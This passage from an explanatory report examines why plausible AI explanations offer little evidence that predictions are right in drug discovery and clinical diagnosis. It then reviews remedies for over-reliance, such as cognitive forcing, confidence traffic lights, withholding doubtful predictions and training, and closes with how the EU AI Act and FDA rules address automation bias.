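|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Inactive | 108 | 72 | 180 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |
| Share active | 12.9% | 5.3% | 10% |

A researcher who chooses only candidates with plausible explanations raises the share of active ones from 10% to 12.9%. In 30 tests, she can expect 3.9 active compounds instead of 3. That gain is worthwhile if the explanations cost nothing, but it is small, even though four fifths of the active compounds have plausible explanations. She would be badly wrong to assume that a candidate with a plausible explanation will probably work.

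The calculation follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a candidate is active start at 20 to 180, or 1/9, and a plausible explanation changes them to

(1/9) × (0.8 / 0.6) = 0.148,

which is a probability of 12.9%. As with the paths for zolpidem, the explanation matters only through the ratio in the second bracket. If that ratio were 1, the share of active ones would stay at 10%, and if it were below 1, a plausible explanation would count against a candidate.

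In general, an explanation is evidence about whether a prediction is right only to the extent that right and wrong predictions produce different explanations. Looking sensible and describing the model faithfully may both contribute to that difference, but neither guarantees it, so researchers have to measure it on predictions already known to be right or wrong.

Even if plausible explanations really are more common among active compounds, they may add nothing to what the researcher learns from the scores. Suppose that 105 of the 200 candidates have high scores, that 15 of those are active, and that all 105 have plausible explanations. The other 95 have low scores and include five active compounds. Of these 95, one of the five active compounds and 18 of the 90 inactive ones have plausible explanations, or 20% of each group. The totals match those in the table. Once the researcher knows a candidate's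 score, the explanation doesn't change the odds that the candidate is active. She would do better to ignore the explanations and choose the candidates with high scores, of which 14.3% are active.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Software computes an explanation from the model's input and prediction, so an ideal user who already had both, and could draw every conclusion from them, would gain nothing from the explanation. Real users can't draw every conclusion, so an explanation might still help them by drawing attention to something in front of them that they had missed.

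Their framework also covers whether the evidence would change a decision. In their example of a physician deciding whether to take a biopsy, the biopsy is worth 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and leaving the patient alone is worth a fixed value between the two, *ε*. The physician should therefore take the biopsy when the probability of disease is above *ε*. With the 200 candidates, explanations move the probability from 10% to either 12.9% or 5.3%. With or without the explanations, a laboratory that tests anything with at least a 3% chance would test every candidate, and one that requires 20% would test none. The explanations could change the decision only if the threshold is between 5.3% and 12.9%.

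Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate how much an ideal user could learn from each of four kinds of explanation alone. Examples of similar or contrasting patients were more informative than SHAP and LIME, another method that scores features, but all four were far less informative than the patient's own data. A similar estimate for paths or highlighted atoms would need a set of candidates that laboratories had already tested.

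The percentages also depend on who is judging. A pharmacologist who knows that CYP2C8 is a liver enzyme would reject the longer path for repaglinide that a less experienced colleague might accept. If such knowledge cut the share of inactive candidates with explanations she finds plausible from 60% to 20%, the share of active ones among her choices would rise to 31%. But she may also throw away a good candidate if the explanation method is faulty. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that nobody can tell by looking whether an unreasonable explanation is the fault of the model or of the explanation method.

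### What tests do not catch

Laboratory tests can reject the 108 inactive candidates with plausible explanations, but no one tests the four active ones with implausible explanations. In the terms used for clinicians, this is under-reliance, and the laboratory will have no record of the error. Every successful drug in its records will have had a plausible explanation even if the explanations are worthless, so this apparent success is not evidence that they work.

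The physician deciding on a biopsy has the same problem, since she doesn't learn whether the patients she doesn't biopsy have the disease. A laboratory, however, can test some of the candidates it would otherwise reject. If it tested 19 of the 76 candidates with implausible explanations, it would find one active compound on average, and over many projects it would learn how many it was missing by preferring plausible explanations. The missed compounds may also be unusually valuable. If a drug works through an unknown mechanism, experts would probably find its explanation odd, though this is an inference from how they judge plausibility.

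Tests also make mistakes. If a test detects every active compound but also passes 5% of inactive ones, about 21 of the 124 plausible candidates would test positive, about five of them falsely. Later tests should remove most of these false positives. Each test is also narrow in scope. Wong and Collins note that predictions of a compound's clinical potential should also cover other bacteria and conditions such as the presence of blood proteins, which can change how a drug behaves.

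Off-label prescribing can bypass the tests. The pain specialist in the DrugExplorer study planned to try promising drugs on some patients before any trial. Wang and colleagues report that the tool interested him because its explanations were consistent with his reasons for some earlier off-label prescriptions. He was judging whether the explanations were plausible, and that kind of judgement would reassure him most about drugs he was already inclined to prescribe. The participants did consider clinical trials essential, "even if only for regulatory purposes", which suggests that some of them did not expect a trial to change their minds.

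A doctor who prescribes from such a list relies, like a researcher, on predictions that are usually wrong, but the consequences fall on a patient. The doctor also gets poor feedback, because a patient who improves might have improved anyway. In this situation, laboratory testing is no longer a reason to discount the clinical findings.

### Graph-based diagnosis

Graph explanations also enter the clinic through diagnosis. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes the use of tissue graphs to support clinical decisions. A pathologist who relies on such a model works under a clinician's time limits, and her patient bears the harm of a mistake. Her situation resembles that of researchers only in the kind of explanation she sees. Her working conditions therefore give no reason to expect less over-reliance than in the studies of X-rays and scans.

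The form of the explanation might make some difference. Highlighted cells are more precise than a coloured patch over a lung, but both show where the model's evidence is without showing what it is. Highlighted cells could therefore plausibly mislead pathologists in the same way.

Graph paths for rare diseases are less like anything tested in the clinical experiments. A geneticist may confirm every step from a child's symptoms to a gene even though a different gene is causing the illness. This does resemble the cases in Kayser's experiment where fairly accurate text made readers more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

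Over-reliance on graph explanations may do more damage in genetic diagnosis than in drug discovery, even though a geneticist can check a path against a real patient. A wrong candidate drug normally goes on to experiments that can reject it, but after a wrong diagnosis no further test is due, and the family may stop looking. Researchers could also study over-reliance more easily in diagnosis, because hospitals have archives of solved cases. An experiment could show specialists right and wrong diagnoses for these cases, with and without the graph explanation, and count how many wrong ones they accept.

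## What reduces reliance on wrong predictions?

Explanations alone have done little to stop people accepting wrong predictions, so researchers have tried other remedies. They have made people decide before seeing the prediction, shown them how uncertain it is, hidden predictions that are likely to mislead, trained people to expect mistakes, and replaced recommendations with evidence for and against.

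Any of these remedies can also make people reject right predictions, so one that simply makes them more suspicious can easily fail to improve their accuracy. If a model is right in 80% of cases, cutting the over-reliance rate by ten percentage points improves users' accuracy only if the under-reliance rate rises by less than 2.5 points (by the formula in the first section).

### Deciding before seeing the advice

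Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think about a case before they can accept its advice. The usual method is to make them enter their own answer first. Other methods delay the advice or ask for an alternative diagnosis. Forcing makes people do some of the checking in advance and shows them when they disagree with the model, but it doesn't make a prediction easier to check.

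The best-known test of cognitive forcing is an experiment with lay participants that Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper about AI-assisted writing.

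The evidence from medical decisions is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, forcing helps least the people who most need prompting to think carefully.

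The GPs in Goddard's study all typed a prescription before they saw any advice, yet they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The order may still matter, because people in the 2026 skin study deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own judgement.

Making people decide before they see the advice can also lead them to defend their first answer against good advice. The GPs failed to correct most of their wrong prescriptions when the advice was right, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may not have been the reason. Deciding first also doesn't help when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. A physician who wrongly writes down "pneumonia" and then sees the same prediction from the model will probably become more confident.

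### Showing how uncertain a prediction is

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that predictions with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Users can then use the score to decide which predictions to check. In the earlier formula for checking, suppose an error causes a loss of 100 and a check catches 60% of errors. Checking a prediction then reduces the expected loss by 3 if the model is 95% likely to be right, and by 24 if it is 60% likely to be right.

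In a 2023 crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for anterior cruciate ligament ruptures on MRI scans of 200 knees, once alone and once with an AI's diagnosis. The diagnosis came with a confidence figure based on the AI's accuracy on 2,273 earlier scans, and a coloured bar warned of low confidence.

With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, above the AI's own accuracy of about 91%. Strong and colleagues, citing an analysis of 52 clinical studies, say it is uncommon for clinicians with AI to do better than either alone. When the AI was right and a clinician had been wrong alone, the clinician ended up with the right answer about 97% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the clinician ended up with a wrong answer about 24% of the time.

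Many of those mistakes occurred when the display gave the AI's confidence as 25%. The researchers had warned everyone that such diagnoses were unreliable, yet in that range the clinicians did worse with the AI than without it. Taken literally, 25% confidence in a yes-or-no diagnosis means the opposite answer is more likely to be right. The clinicians may not have read the number that way, or may have paid little attention to it. Nobody saw the AI's diagnosis without its confidence figure, so we can't rule out that the figure prevented other mistakes.

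Confidence scores are also hard to keep calibrated for unusual patients. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that language models gave confident recommendations for patients unlike any they had been trained on, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. If a model shows 95% when its real chance of being right is 60%, the physician may skip a check that is worth making.

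Expressing a model's uncertainty in words may reduce over-reliance even where expressing it in numbers doesn't. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The participants were people looking up information rather than clinicians making decisions about patients.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

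The strongest result for this kind of warning comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June. The study follows the trial in which errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' scores. A nudge changes how software presents a choice without restricting what people can choose.

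The trial randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to two groups. All of them worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. For the other, the nudge added two things to the panel:

- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to give physicians realistic expectations;
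- a confidence rating for the recommendation in question, with a red, orange or green light.

The rating was the average from three language models made by different companies, listed in the trial's registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the registered plan, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

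Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9; P = 0.016), though the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points in the earlier trial, so the nudge may prevent a good part of the harm. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

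Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so the score is not a rate of over-reliance. If 7.6 points is the average over all six cases, and the nudge changed nothing when the recommendation was sound, then it raised scores on the flawed cases by 15.2 points. If it also made physicians distrust sound advice, and their scores on those cases fell by four points, the gain on the flawed cases would be 19.2 points. The average is the same either way, but the second effect would be worse for a hospital where most of the advice is sound.

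The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. People had inserted these errors into the recommendations, and GPT-5.1 might spot them fairly easily. It may miss more of the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, because it would be rating its own errors, and the other two models may share them. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would show how often the light is green for a wrong diagnosis. Another trial would have to test the two parts of the nudge separately, since every physician in the treatment group could see both.

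### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can hide a doubtful prediction instead of warning about it. This is called selective prediction. In the 2023 knee study, researchers estimated its effect. They found the range of AI outputs in which the AI was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. For those scans, they then replaced each clinician's AI-assisted answers with the answers the same clinician had given alone.

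On this estimate, the AI misled clinicians 77 times instead of 132, and still corrected them 806 times instead of 833. Total mistakes fell from 290 to 265. However, the researchers chose the range using the same answers they tested it on, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. They also assumed that a clinician whose software declines to answer behaves like one who has no software.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. As in the researchers' earlier trial of heat maps, the patients had acute respiratory failure, and clinicians decided which of the same three conditions to treat. Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software hid every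 wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table gives results for the conditions where the software would hide the prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

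Hiding the predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed far more needed ones than they did without AI (p < 0.05). In the terms used for older software, the unneeded treatments are commission errors and the missed ones are omission errors. Clinicians may have taken the missing pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The predictions still shown for the other two conditions may also have drawn their attention. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

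Hiding the wrong predictions helped some clinicians more than others. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points, and hiding them restored 13. Physicians lost ten points and regained two. Clinicians who had used decision support before recovered completely, while those who hadn't regained three of the 12 points they had lost. The study was too small to test these differences, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

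Hiding the predictions restored five of the 12 lost points. If the same share applied to the knee scans, withholding would prevent about 23 of the 55 misleading events in the estimate, fewer than the 27 corrections it would forgo. The tasks are too different for this to be a forecast, but the calculation shows how much the benefit depends on an assumption that failed when tested. Jabbour's software also had an advantage that no real system has, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

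Withholding some predictions can change how people treat the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people making personal finance decisions, using an AI that either always advised them or sometimes declined to. The advice was always appropriate, and the AI declined at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it came less often, apparently because weighing it up each time was tiring. People who rated their own expertise low tended to accept less of it when it came less often. Specialists who ignore good advice might benefit from receiving it less often, but they may also be more willing to accept a wrong prediction that the software fails to withhold.

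### Training people on the system's errors

The best evidence for training is still Skitka's second flight-simulator experiment, in which learning about commission and omission errors reduced only commission errors.

Results with clinicians are less encouraging. A 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in the first ChatGPT trial. The clinicians in the knee study had seen examples of the AI's right and wrong diagnoses beforehand. The 20 who were interviewed afterwards knew that the AI made mistakes but denied that it had misled them. Neither study had an untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

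People who don't believe they have been misled have little reason to behave differently. Showing clinicians their own results might help, including the cases they got right alone and wrong with the AI. A crossover study already records these. Training could also describe where a model fails instead of just warning that it can. A physician who knows that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 knows to check that diagnosis in those patients. Both suggestions follow from the results, but none of these experiments tried them.

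### Evidence for and against each option

A more radical remedy is to drop the recommendation. In an approach called evaluative AI, which Warren and colleagues describe, the software lists the evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. For the man with heart failure, it would list the haze on his X-ray along with the blood test and the other signs that his physician overlooked.

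The physician would then have no diagnosis to accept, but she could still rely too much on the evidence the software chose. If the software left out the blood test, she might not look for it. A language model can also produce a plausible argument for almost any diagnosis, just as one of Bansal's researchers could for every wrong answer on the LSAT.

Two experiments with clinicians came closest to testing evaluative AI. One gave radiologists a ranked list of diagnoses from GPT-4, and the other, Sivaraman's, gave clinicians less prescriptive sepsis advice. Neither approach led to better decisions than a single recommendation. Neither experiment fully tested evaluative AI, and GPT-4's list ranked the diagnoses and gave reasons for each one rather than reasons against it. But both results are reasons not to assume that more options lead to better judgement.

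Warren's fact-checking experiment suggests that lay people value evidence when it is easy to reach. But reviewing evidence takes time, and removing the recommendation would also remove some of the benefit people get when it is right.

### Using the remedies in drug discovery

Clinicians have taken part in tests of confidence displays, withholding, training and the nudge. The main evidence for cognitive forcing and the evidence for showing people the sources come from lay people. None of these experiments involved researchers choosing drug candidates.

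If only 10% of the candidates on a list work, cutting over-reliance by ten points would improve accuracy as long as under-reliance rose by less than 90 points. That makes almost any suspicion look worthwhile, but only because accuracy counts a missed drug and a wasted test equally. If missing an active compound is as bad as wasting 20 tests, under-reliance could rise by only 4.5 points before the remedy did more harm than good.

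Cognitive forcing would need adapting, because an expert may have no opinion about an unfamiliar drug. Before seeing a path, she could write down what the drug would have to do, such as activate a certain protein. A path that doesn't show whether the drug activates or blocks the protein would then have an obvious gap. Software could also hide paths that disappear when the graph changes slightly. But researchers might take a missing path as evidence against the drug, much as clinicians seem to have taken the lack of model output about pneumonia as evidence against pneumonia.

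### What the rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and override it. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate for safety. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so many drug-discovery tools fall outside it.

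The experiments suggest that awareness isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. Lyell's medical students and the clinicians in the knee study all knew that the software could be wrong, but both groups still followed some of its mistakes. A company could satisfy the wording about awareness with a warning on the screen, however often its users followed wrong predictions.

Under American law, by contrast, some software that gives clinicians recommendations doesn't count as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. A statute sets these conditions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on them in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption, so the review condition matters mainly for treatment advice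 and some risk scores.

Being able to check a recommendation doesn't ensure that people will check it. Lyell's students accepted most of the false alerts even though they had a drug reference at hand, and people reading a language model's answers seldom opened the linked sources. These findings weaken the premise that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation won't depend on it.

The kind of basis given for a prediction also matters a great deal. Clinicians can judge a prescribing rule or a trial result on its merits, but a list of influential factors shows them only what moved a score. In the antidepressant experiment, rules appeared to help more than lists when the advice was wrong, but the difference was not significant.

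The FDA has also published guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning, one of which, Strong and colleagues note, focuses on how the clinician and the AI perform together. Testing that performance would tell regulators more than asking whether a review is possible, provided that the test separates the kinds of error. In Jabbour's experiment, hiding the wrong predictions raised accuracy from 50% to 55%, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments their patients needed. A regulator who saw only the two accuracy figures would not know about those missed treatments.
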